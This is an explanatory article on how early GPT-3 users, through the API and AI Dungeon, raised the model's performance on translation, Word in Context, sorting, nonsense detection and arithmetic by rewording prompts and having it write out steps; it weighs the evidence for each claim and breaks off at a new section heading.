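# Early GPT-3 prompt programmers and the claim that sampling shows ability but not its absence

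## GPT-3 in 2020: how it was tested and who could use it

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that takes a piece of text and continues it. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and in June began letting approved outsiders send it text over the internet. Over the next year and a half, players of a text game called AI Dungeon and a handful of independent writers got GPT-3 to do tasks on which the paper had reported weak results or that it had never tested, mostly by changing the text they gave it. Some of them concluded that running a model can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. AI safety researchers later took up this idea.

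Newer models superseded GPT-3 long ago, and its scores don't show what current systems can do. GPT-3 matters here because people based the argument on it. Judging the argument takes some knowledge of how the model worked and what OpenAI had measured.

### From a prompt to a completion

GPT-3 works in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token. When a user sends in some text, the model computes only the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had access to the model from June 2020, puts the vocabulary at about 51,000 tokens.

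Given the text "The capital of France is", the model might assign a probability of 80% to "Paris", 3% to "a" and 1% to "located", and spread the rest thinly over all other tokens (these figures are invented). A much simpler program then picks one token, often at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "Paris", the program adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "The capital of France is Paris", such as a full stop or a comma. This repeats until the text reaches a length limit or the program picks a token that marks the end of a document.

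The user's text is the prompt, the text the loop adds is the completion, and picking tokens this way is called sampling. The prompt and completion together had to fit into 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages of English.

In 2020 GPT-3 was a base model. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next token on about 300 billion tokens of text, most of it from the web, but had not then trained it to follow instructions. This complicates testing, because a base model given a question continues with whatever text its training makes likely, which may not be an answer. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, more questions, or a joke.

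When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story to continue, it often produced replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. They fixed this by putting three earlier news articles before the new headline. People who then tried to tell GPT-3's short articles from real ones were right about 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The model could already write such articles, but the first kind of prompt had not made it likely to.

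### How OpenAI tested the model

In 2020, the usual way to get a language model to perform a task was fine-tuning, which meant training it further on thousands of solved examples of that task. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how well a very large model would do without it. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They kept the parameters fixed during the tests and presented each task in the prompt.

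OpenAI tested GPT-3 in three settings. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains an instruction and the problem, with no solved examples. One-shot testing adds one solved example, and few-shot testing adds as many as will fit, typically between 10 and 100. A few-shot prompt for addition lists entries such as "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124" and ends with a new question followed by "A:". The most likely continuation is then a number, though it may be wrong. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" concedes that zero-shot tests can be "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know from an instruction alone what form the answer should take.

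The procedure was much the same for each of more than two dozen datasets. For every test question, the researchers drew solved examples at random from the task's training set, arranged them in a set format and put the question last. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, usually after correcting for length, and counted the highest as its choice. For open-ended tasks, they generated an answer with beam search, a method that keeps several promising partial completions (here four) instead of committing to one token at a time, and compared it with the reference answer. This produced a score for each task in each setting, for each of eight models of different sizes.

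This is a sensible and practical way to compare models. Even Gwern, who thinks the scores are too low on many tasks, grants that researchers can't repair the prompts for dozens of benchmarks one by one. But each score depends on the prompt format as well as the model, and the format can matter a lot. One of the paper's tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in a plain passage indicates that a single word should follow, and zero-shot GPT-3 got 76.2% right. When Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises and supplied solved examples, the figure rose to 86.4%. With only one solved example in the same format, it fell to 72.5%, below the zero-shot score. The fill-in-the-blank format also lowered the performance of the smallest of the eight models by almost 20%, so whether a prompt was good depended on the model.

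Solved examples might help by teaching the model something new on the spot, or only by making clear which of the things it already learned is wanted. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses terms chosen to be neutral on this question, but suggests that real learning took place in some artificial tasks. When asked to remove stray symbols inserted between a word's letters, GPT-3 succeeded about 8% of the time with no examples and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are unlikely to appear in web text, though this could not be ruled out.

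### Three published results that others disputed

The arithmetic tests consisted of ten sets of 2,000 randomly generated problems, and only an exactly correct answer counted. Brown and colleagues report that, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. Its scores fell to 25 to 26% on four-digit addition and subtraction, and 9 to 10% on five-digit problems. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right and 21.3% of short compound sums such as 9*(7+5).

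OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain the scores. Many of the model's errors were ones a schoolchild makes, such as forgetting to carry a 1. The model was therefore doing some real calculation, though this broke down on longer numbers. The format required the answer immediately after "A:", with no room for working.

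The authors measured translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human one. From French into English, GPT-3 scored 21.2 with no examples, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. The best purpose-built system the authors could find scored 35.0, although they admitted that they did not know the field well and doubted that this was the true record. The prompt's wording also changed when examples were added. With no examples, the prompt was a question asking for the sentence's translation. With one or more, it left out the question and put an equals sign between each sentence and its translation. The published figures therefore can't show how much of the rise from 21.2 to 39.2 came from the examples and how much from the new layout.

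The third result comes from the Word in Context test (WiC), in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% when given 32 solved examples. BERT-Large, a far smaller model from 2018, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning on the task.

On WiC, the authors tried "a number of different phrasings and formulations", and none of them did well. GPT-3 also scored poorly on other tasks that compare two pieces of text, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the authors suggested that it was weak at this kind of comparison. This was a claim about the model based on the failure of the prompts they had tried. It was a reasonable guess, supported by more than a single bad score, so WiC is a better test of the experimenters' argument than the arithmetic or translation tasks.

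### Who could use it

Few people had the access to the model needed to check any of this. OpenAI (2020) announced on 11 June that it would offer its new models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and get a completion back. People had to apply to join the private beta. OpenAI said it was not publishing the model itself because it wanted the revenue, the largest models were too expensive for most outsiders to run, and an API would let it cut off anyone who misused them. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, only "qualified customers" would get access. When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, it said it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API.

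People with access to GPT-3 could not look inside the model. According to Gwern, they also could not fine-tune it in mid-June, although OpenAI's announcement had advertised training on a customer's own data. They could change only the prompt and a few sampling settings, so if GPT-3 did badly at something, all they could do was ask in another way. People with spare time did this a lot. Gwern called it "prompt programming", and others used the name for a while.

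People could also use GPT-3 indirectly, through AI Dungeon, a text adventure that Nick Walton released in December 2019. A player typed any action, such as "go west", and a language model wrote what happened next. The game first ran on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. In Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), Walton reported more than a million monthly players and 18.5 million adventures. His company, Latitude, had early access to GPT-3, and in the summer of 2020 it added a version called Dragon to the game for subscribers. In AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, Walton described Dragon as "GPT-3 based" and fine-tuned on the game's own data.

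Dragon cost $10 a month and required no application. In *GPT-3 space opera*, Sotala (2020) told readers they could use the premium version free for a week and turn on Dragon in the settings. He had found the older game funny, but it quickly became incoherent. He called the results with Dragon "scary" because so many of the replies fitted what he had typed.

Players could also write their own opening text, and some used it for things unrelated to the adventure game. In July, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a reader's letter in its post *GPT-3, etc* (2020) about a player who claimed to have had Dragon write code and poetry, translate between languages and act as a pharmacology tutor. The reader added "if the author is to be believed". That caution is about right for most of what circulated that month, because enthusiasts chose which transcripts to post and left no record of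 how many attempts they had discarded.

Walton himself thought AI Dungeon a bad place to test GPT-3. On 2 August Walton (2020) pointed out on Twitter that his company had altered the model and its settings to suit the game, and that GPT-2 wrote the very first response to any custom opening, a measure to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. One user replied that they were seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the official API. A fair part of the early folklore about GPT-3, successes included, thus describes a modified relative of the model in the paper. (Even the name is no guide. AI Dungeon later gave the name Dragon to a model from another company, AI21.)

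### The experimenters

Besides the game's players, who were mostly anonymous, a few people come up repeatedly. Gwern published a long page of GPT-3's poems, parodies and dialogues, with advice on prompts and a list of the paper's results that he thought were too low. He has revised the page since 2020, so some of it is from after that summer. Arram Sabeti tried prompts meant to draw out the model's uncertainty, and Gwern discusses this work because it used the probabilities of each possible answer. Zachary Robertson, another independent writer, also ran his own experiments and wrote them up.

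Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell turned this kind of work into a research paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), which reported that prompts with no examples could beat few-shot prompts. They suggested that in such cases the examples help the model locate a task it has already learned rather than teach it the task. OpenAI's researchers had left open which of the two happens.

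| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI announces the API as a private beta |
| June 2020 | Gwern starts testing GPT-3 through the API |
| July 2020 | Subscribers to AI Dungeon are using Dragon, some of them for things outside the game |
| 2 August 2020 | Walton warns against judging GPT-3 by AI Dungeon |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell publish their paper |
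| March 2021 | Dragon's quality drops sharply after a change to the system behind the game, according to Gwern |
| June 2021 | Gwern advises readers without API access to wait for it, or to use GPT-J, a far smaller model |

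## Rewording the prompt: tasks that GPT-3 did better when asked differently

A person would read "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence as a request, but a base model processes it as the opening of a document and predicts what usually follows. Reynolds and McDonell give this prompt as an example of a poor one. GPT-3's most common failure with it was to continue with another French sentence. That continuation is plausible because a textbook could well print the same heading above a whole French paragraph.

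Their changes to the prompt rule out such documents one at a time. A line break after the French sentence makes English somewhat more likely to follow. "Translate this French sentence to English" implies that there is only one sentence. Quotation marks show where it ends, although a French passage can also contain quoted dialogue. Labels work best, because when the French follows "French:" and the next line contains only "English:", hardly anything except a translation fits.

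The model's probabilities reflect how everyone who might plausibly have written the text would continue it, not how one particular person would. If the prompt leaves open whether the author is a translator, a novelist or a teacher setting an exercise, repeated completions will be a mix of what all three would write. A good prompt therefore has to rule out the unwanted texts as well as fit the wanted one.

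A familiar scene sometimes works better than an instruction. If a user wants GPT-3 to explain things simply and point out mistakes, Reynolds and McDonell warn that saying so outright may produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows increasingly exasperated. They suggest setting up a conversation between a student and a teacher, where readers already expect this behaviour. This approach has limits because a likely continuation may not be a good one. In one of their prompts, a machine in a story finds the person best qualified to answer a question about keeping advanced AI aligned with human aims, and GPT-3 continued the story by naming Elon Musk.

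### Gwern's advice and Sabeti's stories

Gwern's advice on prompts starts from the same idea. He suggests imagining that the prompt arrived unexplained in an email from a stranger, and asking whether it would read as a request, a joke or spam. If a human reader couldn't tell, there is little reason to expect the model to get it right. He finds it more useful to ask how the desired text would begin if somebody had already written it. One prompt for plain-language summaries opened with "My second grader asked me what this passage means", which makes an explanation fit for a child the natural continuation.

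When a hint isn't enough, he advises writing the beginning of the answer for GPT-3. He had to do this for literary parodies, which GPT-3 would start before drifting into one-line reviews of famous novels or into fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. After he wrote the first two or three sentences of a sample parody, GPT-3 finished it and went on to produce dozens more. He also advises leaving out irrelevant details, because details in human writing are usually there for a reason, and avoiding typos, because careless writing tends to continue carelessly. Lists of keywords had helped steer GPT-2 but seemed useless or harmful with GPT-3.

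All this advice comes from the experience of one heavy user, Gwern. It fits what is known about how base models work, but Gwern mostly didn't count successes and failures, so readers can't tell how much a given change helps.

Arram Sabeti's *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) came a little closer to an experiment. He had the model write story openings under the same invented title and author, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above the title. He presented the story as an award-winning short story in one version and as just a short story in another. In a third version, the line read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and in the fourth it attributed the story to a source from which he expected the worst writing. He published five openings for each prompt, all generated with the same settings, after discarding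 4 of 24 attempts because they weren't stories (one type was a copyright notice).

Sabeti found the order of quality he had predicted. An "award winning" story describes a crowd waiting for a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In a story from the fourth prompt, children dig up long black things with legs, and scientists explain that the things are cockroaches. He also noticed more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fourth group.

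To his credit, he made the prediction before he saw the results. But he judged the stories himself, knowing which prompt had produced each, and there were only five per prompt. The groups also overlap considerably in quality. The fourth includes a competent scene in which a hunter hears something like bare feet moving through mud behind him, and one of the "award winning" openings is the rather flat narration of a ten-year-old from a place called Beartowne. His test makes it plausible that GPT-3 matched the quality of writing its prompt implied, so that a user who wrote a sloppy prompt could get sloppy work from a model capable of better, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

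### Translating French without examples

Reynolds and McDonell measured the effect of rewording on translation from French to English. OpenAI's published scores on this task had risen steeply once the prompt contained solved examples. To test whether the examples were needed, Reynolds and McDonell tried two prompts of their own. The "simple colon" prompt consists of the two labels described above. The "master translator" prompt says that a French phrase is provided, gives the phrase, and continues, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

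They scored the results on a standard set of test sentences with BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human translation that OpenAI had used. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on up to four. Then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is a penalty that equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version. The counts run over the whole test set. A good translation in different words loses points, and a French sentence where English should be scores next to nothing.

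Reynolds and McDonell used two of the smaller models in the API, Babbage and Curie, rather than Davinci, the full-size GPT-3. They reran OpenAI's own prompts on both models for a fair baseline. They couldn't repeat the 64-example version because of API limits, so they used 10 examples.

| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
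| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The paper bases its main claim mostly on the simple colon prompt, which it says did better without examples than the 10-example prompt in OpenAI's style. The colon prompt did much better on Curie, 33.3 to 27.9, but worse on Babbage, 23.5 to 25.1. The master translator prompt supports the claim better because it beat the 10-example prompt on both models, though by only 1.4 points on Babbage.

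None of the new prompts reached the scores OpenAI had published for 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3. On Babbage, they also fell short of OpenAI's published score for one example. The prompts without examples thus beat a version of OpenAI's method that scored 7 to 10 points below the published figures when given one example. Reynolds and McDonell acknowledge this and suggest that OpenAI had changed the API or had used settings it did not report. One possible cause is beam search, which OpenAI used for its published translations and which was not among the API's usual settings.

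Another possible cause is that the table compares models of different sizes. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of Babbage and Curie. Reynolds and McDonell took them to be the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters in OpenAI's paper, and the table uses the published scores for those models. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) relies on a later estimate of about 1.3 billion for Babbage and 6.7 billion for Curie. If that estimate is correct, Curie's results should be compared with the published scores in the Babbage column. Curie's 33.3 with the simple colon prompt is then above OpenAI's result for one example (31.6) but still below its result for 64 (36.4). The rerun with one example is still more than 7 points below the published score, so size can't be the whole explanation.

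The strongest part of the experiment is the comparisons within a single model, which don't depend on any of this. They separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the examples, whereas OpenAI's prompts had changed both at once. On Curie, switching from OpenAI's wording to the colon layout, with no examples in either, raised the score from 18.7 to 33.3. Adding ten examples to the colon layout raised it by another 0.1. On Babbage, the new layout added 7.6 points and the ten examples added 0.6. For this task and these two models, nearly all the improvement came from making it clear that an English translation should come next.

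Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered its score by more than 5 points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 had treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story, so content from the example appeared in the new sentence's translation. GPT-3 is unlikely to treat ten unrelated sentences in a row as one story.

Reynolds and McDonell also saw why OpenAI's prompt without examples did so badly. In many of the failures, the model wrote another French sentence instead of a translation, or a row of underscores as if for a pupil to fill in. This can lower a score considerably. If a third of the outputs contain no English and have normal length, every share in the BLEU formula falls by about a third, so a model that would otherwise score 33 scores roughly 22. Those numbers happen to be close to Curie's score with the colon prompt and the published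 score without examples. Reynolds and McDonell didn't count these failures, so nobody knows whether the real proportion was near a third. They recommended that benchmarks report scores with and without the cases where a model never attempted the task, which would show how much those cases lower the score.

They tested only one language pair because they lacked time and money. They add that simple format changes also improved most of the worst no-example prompts in OpenAI's paper, particularly for question answering, but give no figures.

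### Do examples teach a task or point to it?

Reynolds and McDonell explain their result by what they call task location. Nobody can learn French from ten sentences, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the model's parameters. On this view, a prompt selects translation from the many things the model learned in training. Two labels can do that, and so can a row of examples, because repeating one pattern enough times makes any other continuation unlikely. They still see a use for examples in tasks that need an unusual format that is easier to show than to describe.

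The argument is persuasive for translation, but it needs testing on other tasks. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 26 datasets, for tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. If examples teach a model the task, wrong answers in them should ruin its performance. The researchers therefore compared prompts with no examples, prompts with 16 correctly answered examples, and prompts with 16 examples whose answers they had drawn at random. They tested six models, including the base version of Davinci, and read off each model's choices in two ways.

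Random answers barely mattered. Scores dropped by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, on average by 2.6 on tasks with fixed categories and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Examples with random answers were usually still much better than no examples. (For the two largest models, Davinci included, the researchers could afford only six of the datasets.)

They then corrupted other parts of the examples to find out which ones helped. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. Replacing the possible answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. The models mostly used the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout, which is close to what task location predicts.

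However, when there are two options, half of the random answers are right by chance. Wei and colleagues went further and reversed all the answers in the prompt, so that every favourable review was labelled "negative", but kept the correct answers for scoring. A model that relies on what it already knows will still do well, while one that learns the rule from the examples will score far below 50% because it will apply the reversed rule.

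The base GPT-3 models did neither. With all the labels reversed, their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing and stayed there. OpenAI's later text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, which means it had picked up the new rule and followed it despite its training. In another test, Wei and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the meaningless "foo" and "bar", so that a model could work out the answers only from the examples. Smaller models lost much of their accuracy, while the largest lost little. The researchers grouped Davinci with the small models in this test, despite its 175 billion parameters, because it behaved like them.

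Task location therefore describes the original GPT-3 well on ordinary language tasks, though not perfectly, since consistently wrong examples reduced it to guessing. It describes larger and later models less well. Even for GPT-3, it doesn't fit the results on OpenAI's stray-symbol puzzles, where examples made a very large difference.

### Word in Context and list sorting

GPT-3 could plainly translate to some extent, but it had scored no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Gwern lists Word in Context among the results that better prompting could greatly improve, and gives a figure of over 70%.

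The detailed results of one attempt, run on 1 August 2020, show how this was possible, and also that "over 70%" is a little generous. The method split each question into three prompts. In the first, a character called Tom says the first sentence, the narrator asks him what the word in question means there, and GPT-3 supplies a synonym. The second prompt does the same for the other sentence but still includes the first answer, so GPT-3 can easily repeat the synonym if the meaning hasn't changed. The last prompt gives one synonym to Tom and the other to a character called Jerry, and asks whether the two are basically saying the same thing.

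Every prompt also contained solved examples. GPT-3 wrote the ten sample definitions for nouns and the ten for verbs, and its mistakes were left in. For example, one defines "play" in "Play the casinos in Trouville" as "to cheat". The procedure got 442 of 638 questions right (69.3%), scoring 71.6% on nouns and 65.4% on verbs. It did about equally well whether the correct answer was "same" or "different", so the score didn't come from a bias towards one answer.

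That score is far above chance. On 638 questions, someone guessing would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. The 2020 score also nearly matches that of a fine-tuned BERT-Large, the older model OpenAI used for comparison. The 2020 attempt used the development set, which has public answers and is meant for experimenting, while OpenAI's 49.4% came from the separate test set. Adjusting prompts to raise the score on a public set will overstate the improvement somewhat, but hardly by 20 points.

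It is less clear how much the new score bears on OpenAI's suspicion that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text. The last prompt contained only the two synonyms and not the sentences, so GPT-3 never had to compare the sentences directly. A person had worked out how to break the comparison into parts that the model could manage. OpenAI's researchers may have been right that GPT-3 was poor at direct comparison, and wrong only if we take them to mean that no use of GPT-3 could solve the task.

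A rerun some years later gave the original model a lower score. In *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context* (2023), Matt Brockman of the writing-software company OthersideAI recalls that one of its engineers had found during the GPT-3 beta that a "think-through step" made the task possible. For the rerun, the company tried new prompts that had the model write down what the word meant in each sentence and then judge whether the meanings matched, all in one completion. With ten solved examples, the original Davinci scored 60% when the examples were in plain text, 57% when they were in JSON (a format for structured data) and 55% when they imitated computer code. It scored 47% without examples.

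The title of Brockman's post is true in a modest sense. The original model could beat chance on Word in Context, and the plain-text result is very unlikely to be luck. But the model needed both the intermediate step and the examples to do this, and the more elaborate procedure of 2020 scored 9 points higher than the best of the new prompts. Since the score depends on the procedure, it would be odd to treat any one of these numbers as GPT-3's ability at the task.

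A much simpler change to the prompt produced a similar spread in sorting numbers. When the prompt described the task in plain English, GPT-3 sorted a list of five integers correctly 28% of the time. With ten solved examples, it managed 50%. With no examples but a prompt laid out like documentation for Python code, it reached 76%. These figures circulated informally, without the number of lists tested for each prompt, so they deserve less weight than the translation table. If they are roughly right, they are good evidence for task location, because the Python layout gives no more information about how to sort than the English description does.

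People drew opposite conclusions from this kind of result. An enthusiast could say that GPT-3 had learned to sort and that the English prompt failed to elicit it. A sceptic could answer that a real grasp of sorting would not depend on how the question was worded. Perhaps GPT-3 had been trained on thousands of programming tutorials in which a short jumbled list is followed by the same list in order, and could imitate them as long as the prompt looked similar. Testing longer lists, or lists of unfamiliar things, would help to separate the two explanations, which the three percentages for lists of five integers cannot do.

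### Nonsense questions and "yo be real"

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 what he called a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. GPT-3 answered many ordinary questions well, but it also gave serious answers to nonsensical ones. Critics could take this as a sign that GPT-3 understood neither kind of question.

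GPT-3's defenders argued that the prompt had not given the model the option of rejecting a question. When every question in a list gets a direct answer, the most likely response to a nonsensical one is another direct answer. Other users therefore tried a prompt that began by saying that nonsense should get the response "yo be real" and real questions should get real answers. A user of the forum LessWrong called rictic claimed that with this prompt GPT-3 could often distinguish real questions from nonsense.

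Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 might be responding "yo be real" to any unusual question, sensible or not. Davis (2022) also objected to the wording, because people say such things in response to meaningful questions too, if nobody could be expected to know the answer or care about it. He wrote a new prompt with three options: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions that the model couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He included an example of each, such as a question about the name of Abraham Lincoln's barber for "I don't know".

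Davis then asked about 25 questions and published all of them. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three sensible but odd questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also replied "I don't know" to questions Davis considered quite easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It gave a definite answer to seven questions and got five right.

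Davis also put some of the questions to GPT-3 with rictic's exact prompt. The sensible questions it had dismissed with "yo be real" were dismissed again, and those that had received "I don't know" now received wrong answers. So his changes to the wording can't be blamed for the main result. He concludes that the model was probably doing better than chance at separating the three kinds of question but was not reliable, and that the sample was very small. (By June 2022 OpenAI offered several models under the GPT-3 name, and Davis does not specify which he used.)

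Davis tried only two prompts, and another might work, but that possibility doesn't help defend the original success, which his experiment was designed to test. A model that rejects a few absurd questions and answers a few plain ones may be recognising nonsense or reacting to unfamiliar combinations of words. Lacker's nonsense questions are both absurd and unfamiliar, so they can't show which. Questions about muses and hot dog stands are sensible but unfamiliar, and GPT-3 failed on those. A good result with a new prompt needs this sort of check before it counts as evidence of the ability the prompt's author had in mind.

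### How much wording mattered for GPT-3's successors

OthersideAI also gave the same Word in Context prompts to a series of newer models, so the results can be compared across models. The table combines Brockman's figures with the GPT-4 figures that OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023) added in March of that year. The prompt in the last column contained no examples and imitated code that requires both meanings before the verdict.

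| Model | Plain text, 10 examples | JSON, 10 examples | Code, 10 examples | Code, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci (original GPT-3) | 60% | 57% | 55% | 47% |
| text-davinci-002 | 39% | 63% | 65% | 55% |
| text-davinci-003 | 68% | 69% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 75% | 75% | 73% |

Changing the layout moved text-davinci-002's score by 26 points. Its 39% score probably means that the scoring didn't recognise the form of many completions, since guessing would have landed closer to chance. OthersideAI calls the result "a bit weird" and doesn't explain it. GPT-4's scores varied by only 3 points and stayed above 70% even when the company removed the part of the prompt that had it work out the meanings first. Working out the meanings first had helped GPT-3 succeed in 2020, but it added only about one point to GPT-4's score on this task.

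Part of that steadiness may come from memorisation. Brockman warns that the questions, which are public along with their answers, could have been in the newer models' training data, and a model that has memorised an answer can give it in any format. The results also come from one company, on one task, with a few prompts, and every model in the table is now obsolete.

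## Writing out the steps: arithmetic in AI Dungeon dialogues

GPT-3 had scored above chance on Word in Context when prompted to define a word twice before comparing the meanings. Users had already found that the same idea helped with arithmetic. Characters in the Dragon version of AI Dungeon usually got multiplication problems wrong, as GPT-3 had in OpenAI's tests. In July 2020, some players found that a character could often reach the right answer if they had it solve the problem step by step and explain its work as it went. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), a short account of the technique, credits the discovery to early users of both the API and the game.

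### The dialogues of July 2020

Some of the earliest examples come from AI Dungeon players in the video-game section of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Gwern lists several in his 'inner monologue (AI)' bibliography. In one, the player talks to Holo, a wolf goddess from the Japanese novels *Spice and Wolf*. In another, Lilly, a character in the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, does the arithmetic.

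The fictional setting helped in the same way as a scene between a student and a teacher. If a character has been talking for a while and the player asks her to explain her thinking, she can plausibly spend several sentences on it before she gives the answer.

A product with many digits is hard to guess exactly, so a transcript with correct working is decent evidence that the model could sometimes do the calculation, but it doesn't show how often. AI Dungeon let players discard a reply and generate another, so a player who knew the answer could stop at the first correct reply. A model that is right one time in five has about a 67% chance of being right at least once in five independent attempts.

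On 17 July, a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted two experiments of this kind with AI Dungeon. In the first, the dialogue led GPT-3 to break a problem into steps. In the second, it led GPT-3 through a brute-force search, which means trying the possible answers in turn and checking each. In an invented example, one can find a positive whole number that gives 56 when added to its own square by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until 7 works. This requires no algebra, only small calculations and comparisons.

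Reynolds and McDonell call KaryoKleptid's results impressive, but KaryoKleptid claimed only that the method "seems to work". The post about brute force describes the user teaching GPT-3 the technique. The post is therefore evidence that GPT-3 could follow a procedure a person had chosen, which is a smaller achievement than coming up with one.

### Robertson's list sum

Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) describes a more ambitious attempt, getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which solves a problem by reducing it to a smaller version of itself. For example, the sum of 4, 7 and 2 is 4 plus the sum of 7 and 2, and the sum of 7 and 2 is 7 plus the sum of a list containing only 2. To "amplify" a model here means to get more out of it by dividing a problem among several copies.

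Robertson began by asking GPT-3, through AI Dungeon, how to do such a sum, and told it that the answer had two steps. It explained the first step poorly, so he asked further questions. GPT-3 proposed splitting the list in half. When he objected that the size of the pieces would then depend on the length of the list, it proposed splitting the list into three. Robertson said this was worse, and pointed out that GPT-3 had said it needed only one item. GPT-3 then gave a vague answer about going through the list by position. He asked whether this meant taking the item at position zero and splitting it off, and GPT-3 replied, "Exactly!"

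That last question contains most of the solution. GPT-3 had supplied some of the pieces, but Robertson rejected the bad ones and put the rest together. A reader who looks only at GPT-3's side of the conversation will overestimate how much it worked out.

For the calculation itself, Robertson used two sessions, one to return the first item of a list and the other to keep a running total. The first worked very well after some examples. The second made mistakes, and large additions remained difficult. In the full run, he twice generated a new completion because GPT-3 hadn't given an answer. Robertson decided what each session should do and when, as a short computer program would, while GPT-3 picked out items and did small additions.

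He kept the first completion unless he said otherwise, linked to the complete sessions, and later admitted that finding the right prompts was so hard that he almost quit several times. Most GPT-3 demonstrations that summer were much less well documented.

His readers still raised good objections. One worried that the most widely shared examples would be those in which the human's contribution was hardest to see. Another pasted Robertson's opening question into the game with Dragon switched on, and was told to count the items, find the one at the top of the list and use a function called "recursive_sum()". Robertson thought this reader had given up too soon and should have kept talking to it. But according to Walton, the weaker GPT-2 wrote the first response to any custom opening, so the reader may not have been testing GPT-3.

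None of these dialogues was a controlled test. A controlled test would have given the same model a fixed set of problems with and without written steps, and nobody would have chosen follow-up questions based on the replies.

### One pass through the network

GPT-3 computes the probabilities for each token in one pass through its 96 layers, no matter how hard the token is to predict. The first layer takes in the text, each later layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last layer produces the probabilities.

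To multiply 37 by 24, a person might work out that 37 times 20 is 740 and 37 times 4 is 148, then add them to get 888. If GPT-3 has to give the answer immediately, it must do something equivalent in a single pass, or a few passes if the answer takes up several tokens. But if it first writes "37 times 20 is 740", those words become part of the input to the next pass. It can then use 740 without calculating it again, so each pass has to do only a small part of the work.

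Reynolds and McDonell compare this to an exam, where people can rephrase a question in their heads, cross out options or use scratch paper before answering. A test that takes the model's first token as its answer gives it no chance to do any of that. The two researchers suspected this partly explained why GPT-3 had scored barely above chance on some sections of a large multiple-choice test, although its open-ended writing showed considerable knowledge.

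The steps also have to come before the answer. Once a wrong answer is in the text, an explanation that follows is likely to justify it. Reynolds and McDonell therefore recommend openings such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices", which delay the answer.

GPT-3 didn't write out the steps without being asked, even though doing so works much better. Gwern suggests that this style is rare in the text GPT-3 learned to imitate, because people who write down a sum usually write down only the result. He goes too far when he says that answering immediately is impossible for such a model, since GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right that way. Answering immediately does get harder as more steps depend on earlier ones, which fits the steep drop in GPT-3's scores on longer numbers.

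### How errors multiply

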